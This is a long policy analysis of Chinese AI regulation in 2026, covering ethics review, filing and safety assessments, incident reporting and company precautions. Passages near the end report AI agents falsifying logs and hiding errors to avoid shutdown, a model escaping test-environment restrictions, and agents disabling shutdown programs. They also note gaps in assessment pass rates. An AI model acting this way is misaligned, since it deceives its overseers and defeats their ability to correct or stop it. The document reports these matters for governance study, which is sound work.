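In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours. For the riskiest kinds of work, it should finish its own part within 36 hours. The 2023 rules count outside experts' time towards the 72 hours, which would leave the experts the other 36. The same rules forbid using an emergency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards.

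### Work that needs expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI development need a second review, by experts whom the authorities choose:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or steer opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

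MIIT and the science ministry took these entries almost word for word from the 2023 list, which also covered synthetic species, human stem cells in animal embryos, changes to inherited genes and invasive brain implants. The list therefore has no entry for dangerous abilities that AI models have gained since then. A model that could help design a pathogen would need expert re-examination only if it also fitted one of the three descriptions. The two ministries can change the list whenever they see a need.

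The company's own committee must first approve the project. The company then applies to the provincial authority, or to a central ministry if the company is a large state-owned enterprise under central control. The authority or ministry appoints at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the company's committee. They examine whether the committee's decision complied with the rules and was reasonable, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on a conclusion. The company should receive the result within 30 days.

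The committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion, though the 2026 measures do not explicitly say that the opinion is binding. Under the 2023 rules, however, it is a violation to start listed work that has not passed expert re-examination, so a committee that overruled the panel would expose its company to punishment. The penalty would have to come from another law.

### A chemical plant's control system, with dates

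Suppose a private company wants to build a system that adjusts temperature, pressure and flow in a plant's reactors without input from an operator. The system falls under the list's entry on highly autonomous systems. The dates below are invented, but the time limits come from the measures and the 2023 rules.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The company's ethics committee accepts the application | |
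| 24 June | The committee sends it back, because the emergency plan covers broken sensors but not false readings from an attacker | 30 days from acceptance |
| 15 July | The committee reviews the revised plan and gives preliminary approval | No separate limit for a second look |
| 20 July | The company applies to the province for expert re-examination | |
| 19 August | The panel's answer is due | 30 days from the application |
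| 24 August | The committee gives final approval | |
| 23 September | Last day to register the project on the national ethics platform | 30 days from approval |
| 24 February 2027 | The first follow-up review is due | Normally every six months for listed work |
| 31 March 2027 | The company's annual reports on the committee and the project are due | 31 March each year |

The company gets its approval in just under three months. The panel can ask the engineers for explanations but does not have to test the system, which the company may not have built yet in August. The greatest danger comes later, when the company moves the finished system from a simulation to live reactors. The measures have no specific rule for this step, but they require a new ethics review and a new expert re-examination for a major change in risk, and connecting the system to real chemicals should surely count as one.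 A company that disagreed could wait for the next follow-up, which might be up to six months away.

### Safety assessment and filing for generative AI

The CAC's filing system covers generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers apply through their local cyberspace office. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) distinguishes full filing from local registration, which is for apps that directly call an already filed model. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration.

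Apps already on the market must display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use. The authorities can also exert control through app stores. In November 2026 Apple added a page for declarations about generative AI apps in mainland China to its developer portal, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

TC260's technical document of February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), set out how to assess a service. Providers could carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. They had to record whether they met each requirement and attach evidence.

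An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the assessment's legal part. These signatures made it harder for the company to blame a junior engineer for a false report, but they did not subject the model to independent testing.

The 2025 national standard that replaced this document keeps most of the 2024 figures. It supports filing and registration, according to its introduction in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It has no rule on signatures, though the filing authorities may still want them.

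| What the assessor tests | Smallest test set | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, once by hand and once by software | At least 90% acceptable each time |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
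| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The questions that a model should answer are meant to detect excessive caution. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health, so a provider cannot pass the assessment by blocking every sensitive topic.

Only the 90% pass rate for answers is in the main text of the national standard. The sizes of the question banks and the other rates in the table are in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260 also downgraded the list of risks from "normative" in 2024 to "for reference" in 2025. A provider therefore has somewhat more room to argue for a different method, though an official who wants a number will probably still use the appendix.

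An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the standard's 31 risks, which fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (8), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7) and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services (2). Of these risks, endangering another person's physical or mental health comes closest to covering a request for instructions on making a poison.

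The pass rate gives weak protection against such a risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on danger to health. If the assessor draws 1,000 questions at random, about 10 will be on that subject. A model could answer all 10 dangerously, answer everything else well and score 99%. Even if all 20 came up and the model failed every one, it could still score 98%. The standard sets no minimum score for any single risk, so a pass shows that the model usually behaves acceptably across a wide range of topics, but not that it will refuse to help someone poison another person.

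The refusal test might also miss the problem, because its questions only have to cover the groups on core socialist values and discrimination. A provider would include a question about poison if it classed the question as promotion of violence or as content that another law prohibits, but it could fill the question bank without one.

In 2024 TC260 warned providers about some graver dangers: AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the warning was in the chapter on general provisions, and the assessment covered only the four chapters after it, so a provider could meet every requirement it had to report on without testing for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard omits the warning, and TC260 discusses such dangers in the non-binding Safety Framework instead.

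The 2025 standard requires protection "appropriate to the level of risk" when a service is used for critical infrastructure, automatic control, medical information and some other sensitive work. It does not specify the protection, and under its reference method the assessor checks the provider's technical plans for it without running any tests.

### MIIT's safety benchmark

On 13 July 2026, a research centre under MIIT invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark for AI models, with applications due the next day, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex needs and that the industry required a standard testing platform.

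The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. The two lists are probably the same or close to it, since the research centre helped draft the standard.

The centre's planned testing methods would be an improvement. It plans to run large numbers of automatically varied inputs through models, stress-test them and have people oversee the results. It also wants to test "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. These tests show what a determined user can get out of a model, beyond the ordinary use that a fixed bank of questions covers. If the centre uses the same tests for every company, officials could also compare models, which is difficult when each provider writes its own questions.

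None of the six dimensions plainly covers the ability to plan a cyberattack, help make a weapon or escape human control. The announcement also did not require a good score for release. For now, the benchmark is a project to build a test, and its effect will depend on whether the CAC accepts the results in filings or MIIT's ethics panels ask for them.

### How a filing can replace expert re-examination

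A company developing a public chatbot would normally need expert re-examination by an outside panel, because a chatbot can steer public opinion. Article 26 of the Ethics Review Measures exempts the company from this step if both the service is already subject to registration, filing or official approval, and the authority in charge makes ethical compliance a condition of approval or part of what it supervises. The company still needs its own committee's approval, and the article does not remove the six-monthly follow-ups.

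MIIT's science and technology department wrote in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that the purpose is to reduce companies' compliance burden. That is reasonable where two agencies would otherwise ask the same questions. Recommendation and deepfake services that can influence public opinion already have to file their algorithms, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

The filing assessment, however, is mostly about what a chatbot writes, while an ethics panel would check whether the committee had properly considered if users can control the system and if the developer is ready for an emergency. Expert re-examination also comes before development, when changing a design costs little, whereas a filing comes before release, after the company has paid for and built the model. A developer that skips the panel because it intends to file may have no outside scrutiny during the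 months in between.

Article 26 also mentions registration, the lighter procedure for apps that use someone else's filed model. Suppose an app that advises farmers on mixing pesticides counts as a listed system. The company that built it might argue that local registration excuses it from the panel, even if nobody outside the company has asked what happens when the advice is wrong. That argument would fail if the local office does not review ethics, because the second condition would not be met. The CAC's notice does not settle whether the local office reviews ethics.

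The exemption in the 2023 rules was tighter. It referred to administrative approval and similar measures, and included a reminder for both the authorities and the organisation doing the work to carry out their ethical duties strictly. The 2026 article explicitly mentions registration and filing, and omits the reminder.

### Committees inside the bodies they review

A company chooses most members of its ethics committee and provides the committee's staff, offices and money. Members may know that rejecting a project will make their colleagues lose a year's work. The committee also hears appeals against its own decisions. Under the 2023 rules, the company is the first to investigate its own violations.

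In-house review is practical because committee members understand the technology, can see confidential plans and can question the engineers quickly. A ministry would need a very large staff to review every risky AI project in the country. The measures require companies to ensure that committees can work independently, and members must declare conflicts of interest and withdraw when required. But the rules do not specify how many members must come from outside the company, so a committee of seven could include five or six employees.

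Service centres offer a more independent review. Local authorities or ministries set them up and supervise them, and any organisation can commission a review from them. The final measures bar a centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, which the provision on centres in the 2025 draft did not. But a company with a competent committee does not have to use a centre, so the companies with the most advanced models are the least likely to need one.

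MIIT piloted the system from 1 June to 30 November 2026. The pilot took place in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes plans for local centres to help organisations without committees and for provinces to hold at least three expert reviews, whose lessons would be used to update the list. Regions that performed well could expect publicity and funding. Whether this encourages strict reviews depends on what MIIT counts as good performance, since a city that wants to attract AI companies has reason to approve their projects quickly.

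Registration and annual reports let the authorities see some of what committees do. An organisation must register the committee's members and rules on the national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and each listed project within 30 days of approval. An official could notice that a company with hundreds of AI engineers had registered no listed projects and ask why.

These records help officials supervise committees, but officials receive them after the committee has made its decision. Projects not on the list don't have to be registered individually. If the chemical company's committee decided that its system was not "highly autonomous" because an operator could press a stop button, the project would skip both the expert panel and the project register. The authorities would have to learn of the mistake from the committee's annual report, a complaint or an accident.

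### Models that stay inside the laboratory

If a laboratory trains a model that can plan attacks on power stations but keeps it for internal use, it does not need to file the model, because filing covers services for the public. The model should still need ethics review, because the Ethics Review Measures apply to research and an attack on the power supply would threaten life and public order.

In practice, the laboratory could get through ethics review without any outsider seeing the model. Its staff might decide that the project raises no ethical risk and never apply. If they did apply, they could describe the expected use as testing power companies' defences and leave out what a thief or a disloyal employee might do with the model. The laboratory's own committee could then approve the project.

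People from outside the laboratory would review the model only if it were on the list for expert re-examination, and it might not be. An agent that carried out attacks by itself could count as a highly autonomous system for a setting with safety risks. A model that wrote a plan for a human to follow probably would not, even if the plan were just as dangerous. The laboratory's committee makes the first decision on which description fits.

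The measures offer some protection. Anyone, including an employee, can report a violation to the authorities, and the committee could stop the work if a follow-up review showed that the model had become more capable than the laboratory expected. Both safeguards depend on somebody inside the laboratory recognising the danger and being willing to act.

Changing the list would help more. Without a new law, MIIT and the science ministry could add an entry for models that can, for example, plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen, whatever their developers intend. A laboratory could then no longer avoid the panel by keeping its model off the market. The panel would still need a way to measure those abilities, and neither the filing standard nor the announced plan for MIIT's benchmark provides one.

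## Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

An AI system can pass an ethics review and a safety assessment and still go wrong after release. Chinese texts on preparing for such problems combine four tasks. The table illustrates them with the example of an AI-run power grid.

| Task | On the power grid | Chinese texts | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: watching a running system | Software records every command the AI sends | Ethical Norms, Article 17; Xi Jinping's call of April 2025 | Suppliers; the state |
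| Assessment: judging a system at one point in time | Engineers test the AI in a simulator before connecting it | Ethical Norms, Article 8; ethics review and filing rules | Officials; developers and providers |
| Early warning: alerting people before harm | Dispatchers learn that a line will overload in ten minutes | Ethical Norms, Article 8; Xi's call | Officials; the state |
| Emergency response: limiting harm | Staff disconnect the AI and restore power by hand | Ethical Norms, Article 17; Xi's call; guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Suppliers; the state; agent developers |

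A company can do well at monitoring, early warning or emergency response and neglect the other two. A grid operator might log every command but assign nobody to read the logs, or receive a warning in time but have no way to switch the AI system off.

### From the Ethical Norms to the agent guidelines

Article 17 of the Ethical Norms applies to suppliers, meaning anyone who produces, operates or sells AI products and services. In AGORA's translation, suppliers should monitor their systems, deal promptly with users' feedback and prevent systemic failures. They should also draw up emergency mechanisms, plan how to compensate people for losses, and be ready to help others intervene lawfully in a system. No other article of the Norms mentions compensation.

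These duties suit a company that runs its own service better than one that sells a product. A chatbot provider can see every conversation. The maker of a robot arm may lose contact with the arm once a factory has installed it, and the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is running it. Article 21 helps a little by asking users who find safety flaws to report them to those concerned and help fix them. Neither article sets a deadline or requires a report to the authorities.

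On 25 April 2025, Xi called for a system of AI monitoring, risk warning and emergency response while chairing a study session on AI development and regulation held by the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body. Much of the session concerned development, and Xi also urged breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, according to a Xinhua report reprinted by the Party committee of a school attached to Shaanxi Normal University (2025). His call for a monitoring system set a task for the Party and the state but placed no legal duty on companies.

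AI Safety in China links the call in Xi's speech to an emergency response guide that TC260 published that September. The speech may have helped the work progress, but the work had already begun. TC260 released a draft of the guide for comment in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

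The agent guidelines of May 2026 are more specific. Developers should detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and get better at intervening in it, The Straits Times reports. Intervention is more useful with an agent than with a chatbot because an agent usually works in steps, and its developer can stop it between steps. A chatbot has often finished a dangerous answer by the time a monitor notices it.

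Besides loss of control, the guidelines name data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, so they cover agents that attackers have corrupted as well as agents that go wrong by themselves. A duty to improve an ability is hard to enforce unless someone sets a minimum standard. Stopping within a minute might be enough for a shop's purchasing agent but could be far too slow for an agent on a power grid.

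### TC260's guide to AI emergencies

TC260 adopted its guide on 15 September 2025 and released it a week later. It wrote the guide to support the generative AI measures, and service providers and the departments that handle incidents can use it. As a practice guide, it has no binding force of its own.

A provider first decides what type of incident it faces. AI Safety in China lists three:

- content incidents, in which a service produces illegal or harmful information, including explanations of how to hack a system or steal data
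- data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and poisoned training data
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or flooding a service with requests until it fails

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories, including these three. The difference probably comes from the national standard GB/T 20986-2023, which divides cybersecurity incidents into ten classes. TC260 followed that standard's method, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025).

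Next, the provider rates the severity of the incident from Level 1 (especially major) to Level 4 (general), based on the importance of the services and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. TC260's example of Level 1 is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security, and its example of Level 2 is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. A chatbot's false alert about a burst dam could fall at any level, depending on how many people saw it and what they did.

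The rest of the guide covers four stages of work.

To prepare for incidents, the provider writes a plan for each type and level of incident, forms a response team, trains staff and holds drills. It also keeps a risk knowledge base, keyword lists and a regularly updated set of tests. The keyword lists help explain why Trivium China chose the headline *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), although much of the guide concerns ordinary data and network security.

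Software monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, along with system traffic, and automatically alerts staff when something looks wrong. Keyword matching can catch a conversation that mentions a known poison, but it would probably miss a user who asks about each step separately in innocent terms.

To respond to an incident, the team confirms its level, activates the plan, investigates and contains the damage. It may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and it tests the service before restoring it. From Level 3 upwards, the provider should report to regulators immediately. Less serious incidents go into routine reports. *China’s New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes a case from the 2024 draft in which an AI system gave misleading medical information. The response was to stop the information from spreading and correct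 it.

**Review.** The provider audits how it handled the incident, shares what it learned and updates its plans and training.

These steps are more useful when companies adapt them to their own work. In *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (2026), lawyers at Han Kun report that many companies copy template emergency plans that do not fit their business. They recommend drills for frequent, high-risk events such as ransomware and user data leaks, involving the technical, legal, business and public relations teams.

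### A mass leak, level by level

If an attacker copies conversations from a chatbot that answers health questions, the company has to grade the leak under both TC260's guide and the CAC's general rules on cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's rules apply whether or not a service uses AI. Their levels have almost the same names as TC260's, but the CAC's rules include numerical thresholds.

| People whose data leaked | Level under the CAC's rules |
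|---|---|
| 50,000 | General, unless the leak meets another threshold |
| 1.2 million | Relatively major (threshold: 1 million) |
| 12 million | Major (threshold: 10 million) |
| 120 million | Particularly major (threshold: 100 million) |

An incident moves to a higher severity level if it meets any one of that level's thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025). For example, a leak of 50,000 people's data would be classed as relatively major if it caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan.

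The thresholds for personal data are based on the number of people affected, regardless of how intimate the data are. A leak of 50,000 people's conversations about mental illness could do more harm than a leak of a million email addresses, yet only the second would cross the threshold. TC260's guide is better in this respect because the importance of the data affects the level. The leak affecting 1.2 million people might be Level 2 under the guide, as a mass leak of sensitive data, and one level lower under the CAC's rules.

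If 12 million people are affected, the company's week might look like this. The times are invented, but the limits are real.

| Time | Step | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | Software detects the copying and alerts the response team | |
| Monday, 02:30 | The team blocks access, saves the logs and grades the leak as major | |
| Monday, 06:00 | The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |
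| Monday, 07:00 | The provincial office reports to the national CAC | 1 hour after receiving the report |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | The company reports the break-in to the local police | 24 hours |
| Thursday, 06:00 | The company explains the cause, if it did not know it on Monday | 72 hours after the first report |
| Within 30 days of resolving the incident | The company submits a full review | 30 days |

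The 02:00 alert is an early warning only for users whose data the attacker has not yet copied. A warning about a suspicious login the week before might have protected everyone.

The company must also decide when to tell its users. Chinese law requires it to notify people whose personal information has leaked, unless it has taken effective measures to remove the risk. Han Kun's lawyers call this one of the hardest decisions in practice. An announcement can cause a public outcry and prompt questions from regulators the company has not yet informed. If the company stays silent and the risk turns out to remain, it faces heavier penalties.

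### Which reporting duties are binding

The four-hour limit comes from the CAC's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone in China who builds or operates a network or provides services through one. They therefore cover a laboratory that never releases its models, even though the generative AI measures do not.

A cyber incident is an event that harms a network, an information system, or its data and business applications, and has an adverse effect on the state, society or the economy. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) lists attacks, human action, and defects in software or hardware as possible causes. An AI system's mistake can therefore be reportable if it has these effects.

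Several deadlines can apply to the same event:

| Who must report, or what they must report | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The department protecting that infrastructure, and the police |
| Central and state bodies and their direct affiliates | 2 hours | Their department's cyberspace office |
| Other network operators | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace office |
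| Some financial incidents | 1 hour | Financial regulator |
| Suspected crimes such as hacking | 24 hours | Local police |
| Flaws in network products or services that threaten national security or the public interest | 24 hours | Regulators |
| Security vulnerabilities in network products | 2 days | MIIT's information-sharing platform |

The CAC's incident reporting measures specify how serious an incident has to be, how quickly the report must arrive and what it must contain. They set no fines, and Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) says they create no new substantive obligations. They are still binding, because statutes already require companies to report incidents and punish those that fail to. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* notes that one such duty was in Article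 25 of the Cybersecurity Law before its recent renumbering. Officials can therefore apply a statutory penalty to a late report, which they cannot always do for violations of the Ethics Review Measures.

If personal information is involved, the maximum fine for a grave violation is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A company may receive a lighter penalty or none if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time. This gives companies a reason to follow guides such as TC260's, since a tested plan helps show that they were prepared.

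Law firms disagree about whether companies must report "general" incidents, the lowest level. Latham & Watkins thinks the deadlines apply at every level. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* places the threshold at "relatively major", and Mayer Brown agrees. Yang points out that the official reporting website offers only the top three levels, which supports the second reading. Yang still suggests that cautious companies report general incidents until the CAC clarifies the rule.

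The measures do not specify when the four-hour reporting period starts. Zhong Lun counts it from detection, and Latham & Watkins think this is the likely reading. Under this reading, a company with poor monitoring may have more time to report because it notices the problem later. The rule on lighter penalties partly corrects this, since a company that neglected monitoring would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable precautions.

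The 24-hour rule on flaws in network products, set by the Network Data Security Management Regulations, is the closest of these duties to early warning because it can apply before anyone is harmed. A developer that discovered outsiders could take over its agent and use it to enter power companies' networks would have a strong reason to report the flaw. It is less clear whether the rule covers a dangerous ability that the developer built into the model on purpose, because an ability that works as intended is hard to call a defect.

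### AI in the national emergency plan

For the most serious events, the authorities use the national emergency plan. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council released a new version on 25 February 2025, the first in nearly 20 years, according to *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力* (2025), a newsletter from Peking University's institute for urban governance. The newsletter mainly discusses how AI could help officials carry out the plan.

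The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events such as terrorism (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). This classification does not list AI. It counts cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents as accidents, alongside workplace accidents, fires and nuclear accidents. Elsewhere, the plan lists AI safety among the subjects authorities should monitor.

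Officials would therefore classify most AI disasters by their effects. If an AI system blacked out a city, they could treat the event as a failure of public facilities or a cybersecurity incident. If a terrorist used a chatbot's instructions to release a poison, officials would treat the attack as terrorism and a medical emergency. The plan allows for this overlap, since it recognises that one kind of emergency can set off another.

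Classifying incidents by effect makes sense for rescue work, because an ambulance crew does not need to know which model gave the bad instructions. But someone has to identify the model quickly. If 20 other cities use it to run their grids, their operators need a warning before it repeats the mistake. A cybersecurity team might trace the fault and warn the other cities, but it would look first for an attacker, and in this case there isn't one.

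Sector-specific plans have similar limits. For example, MIIT's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）* covers data that has been altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. It would help a factory whose robot data had leaked, but it would not help much if a robot injured a worker without any data being compromised. Workplace safety officials are responsible for that kind of accident.

### What the system would miss

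TC260's guide has no category for help with weapons. A provider could still treat a poison recipe as a content incident, since the national standard on generative AI lists endangering other people's health among its risks. Rating the incident's severity is a bigger problem. If a chatbot gave the recipe to one user, the company has lost no business and society has not yet suffered harm. By those measures, the incident could be Level 4 and go into a routine report, although the police may have only hours to find the user.

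The CAC's reporting measures would not close this gap, because the chatbot's answer did not damage a network or its data. The generative AI measures require a provider to report users it discovers engaging in illegal activity, but they set no deadline in hours.

TC260's guide also omits loss of control, but the broader national standard has classes for abnormal behaviour and for other incidents, so a provider could classify an agent's escape under one of them. The CAC's measures would also apply if the agent cut power to part of a city. An incident that cuts power to more than 100,000 people is graded at least "relatively major", and a software defect counts as a cause.

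The CAC's measures probably do not require a laboratory to report a near miss, such as a model getting past the restrictions of a test environment before staff stop it from doing any damage. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past such restrictions at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. If a Chinese laboratory did not report a similar incident, other laboratories might learn of the weakness only when their own models exploited it. Aviation investigators study near misses for this reason, and the case for doing so is at least as strong for AI, whose worst accidents have not happened yet.

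Monitoring may also fail because the monitored system interferes with it. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten advanced models in situations where they could complete a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models had rates of misaligned behaviour above 65%. According to AI Safety in China's summary of *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, an agent facing possible shutdown would falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. The dilemmas were staged, so the rates do not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work, but the findings are still a good reason to keep logs where the agent cannot change them.

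The same newsletter describes a more hopeful result from Tianjin University, where researchers built AIR, a tool that detects an agent's mistakes while it works, guides it through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. AIR detected incidents, repaired the damage and removed the cause with success rates above 90% for each. However, it relies on the agent to carry out the repairs with its own tools, which is reasonable when the agent has simply made a mistake but much less safe when it is trying to avoid being switched off.

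Later documents fill part of the gap. Version 3.0 of the Safety Framework describes agents that disable shutdown programs or break out of tests, which gives monitors a clearer idea of what to look for. But it is guidance, so it cannot require companies to report such behavior. TC260's January 2026 draft guide to AI application security adds human takeover, rollback to an earlier state and emergency shutdown. These measures are appropriate for an agent that no longer follows instructions, but the draft is not binding either.

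TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards. It recommends limits on how freely an agent can act and ways for people to intervene in a running system. AI Safety in China says these measures reflect some concern about loss of control, but that the report deals mainly with more immediate problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another.

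Six of the eight standards are priorities for the next one to two years. The first is likely to be a general security framework for agents, and others would cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among agents and the classification of their uses. None is about emergency reporting. TC260 could more quickly add loss of control and weapons assistance to its existing guide, and tell providers to grade such incidents by the harm they could cause. The CAC would have to change its own measures to make laboratories report these incidents, and it would need a basis in higher law for any duty beyond the existing statutes.

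## What regulators and companies have done in practice

Chinese AI rules have changed company conduct most clearly where a binding rule had a start date and covered something inspectors could see, such as a label or a chatbot. There is much less evidence that the non-binding norms on dangerous uses have done so. In 2026 a few companies took precautions that no AI rule appears to have required.

### Filings and penalties

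By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions under the CAC's system, which clearly reaches well beyond a few large companies. But the count covers only services that got through, so it doesn't show how many the authorities rejected or how many providers had to fix a dangerous model first.

In April 2026 the CAC penalised three ByteDance apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to agentic-phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026). This automated news digest describes the action as a move from warnings to penalties. It is weak evidence for the details, but China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also reports tougher enforcement that year, which it attributes to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

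A missing label can matter for public safety. If someone fabricates a video of a burst dam, a label might stop viewers from fleeing their homes. But the same rule covers harmless AI-generated videos, and the violation in either case is the missing label.

The measures on AI companions had a larger effect. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed the feature that let users create chatbots with custom personas before the measures took effect on 15 July, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. ByteDance's platform alone had hosted more than 8 million such chatbots by May 2024. The measures require a platform whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly active users to submit a security assessment to its local cyberspace office. The Shanghai office had shut down 14,000 chatbots by late July.

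The best evidence that a Chinese AI rule changed conduct is that three of the country's largest technology companies closed their chatbot persona feature before anyone had fined them. This doesn't show that the chatbots were dangerous, because the companies may have found closing the feature cheaper than checking millions of personas.

The Shanghai closures also come closest to enforcement against physical harm, since the companion measures ban content that encourages suicide, but ASPI's account does not link the closures to any death or injury. No publicly reported penalty against an AI company in 2026 appears to be based on a danger to life.

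This could have innocent explanations. If a factory robot injured a worker, workplace safety officials would handle the case, and it might never appear in a list of AI penalties. The CAC could also make a provider fix a dangerous chatbot during filing without announcing it. But other companies learn what to worry about from published penalties, which so far have concerned labels and companions.

### How far the ethics review trials have got

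MIIT's ethics review pilot ended on 30 November 2026, and no figures on its results appear to be public yet. Xinhua's report on vice minister Xin Guobin's press conference in late August, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, names no cities and does not give the number of projects that committees had approved, revised or rejected.

Those numbers matter because a committee could report a smooth trial even if it approved everything. The minimum is only three expert reviews per province, so even a pilot that met its target might produce few cases to learn from.

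The ministry promoted its approach abroad before it had the results. According to ASPI, it released an action plan for an international framework on AI ethics at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July.

CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, has indicated that it will explore setting up a service centre for ethics review, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT already tests AI models, so its centre could check some developer claims that an ordinary committee might have to accept without verification.

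### Company precautions

Many Western developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company looks for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. None of the three Chinese developers covered by Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published one. The institute, a non-profit focused on reducing large-scale risks from technology, attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their leadership on safety. It describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI.

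Alvin Wang Graylin, who visited the Shanghai conference for Asia Society, similarly found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and already consider the existing rules burdensome. Several people told him that US chip restrictions make safety worse because laboratories short of computing power test less. This argument serves companies that also want the chips for training, though thorough testing does require a lot of computing power.

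If companies do little more than regulators require, they may not test for dangers that the filing tests leave out, such as help with cyberattacks.

Z.ai went further in August 2026. It announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill and worked with vetted security partners during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

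A two-week delay before releasing a model's weights can help, but only briefly. If a partner discovered in the first few days that GLM-5.3 could break into software that hospitals use, the software's maker might publish a fix before the weights came out, but many hospitals would take months to install it. Once the weights were out, anyone could run the model, and Z.ai could no longer refuse a customer or watch for misuse. Still, Z.ai gave up time in a fast-moving market, and the filing standard did not require it to.

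Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot also limited the use of its Kimi model for offensive hacking. Such limits work best on a service that the developer hosts, because someone who runs a copy can remove them. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for developers to run on their own devices, so most people have to use Moonshot's service or another company's. Another company could still host the model without Moonshot's limits.

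ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety is harder to judge. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the Seed team that builds ByteDance's models. Its head is Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility at TikTok. The department's rank would matter more if its head could stop a model's release. The department reportedly grew out of a data team, and its listed duties are finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting data standards and evaluating quality. Clean data can make a model safer, but none of these duties involves testing for dangerous abilities.

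### The argument over open weights

Z.ai's delay came during a debate about whether Beijing would let companies keep publishing their best models. In July 2026 analysts warned that regulation might soon change as Chinese models caught up with the frontier (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights.

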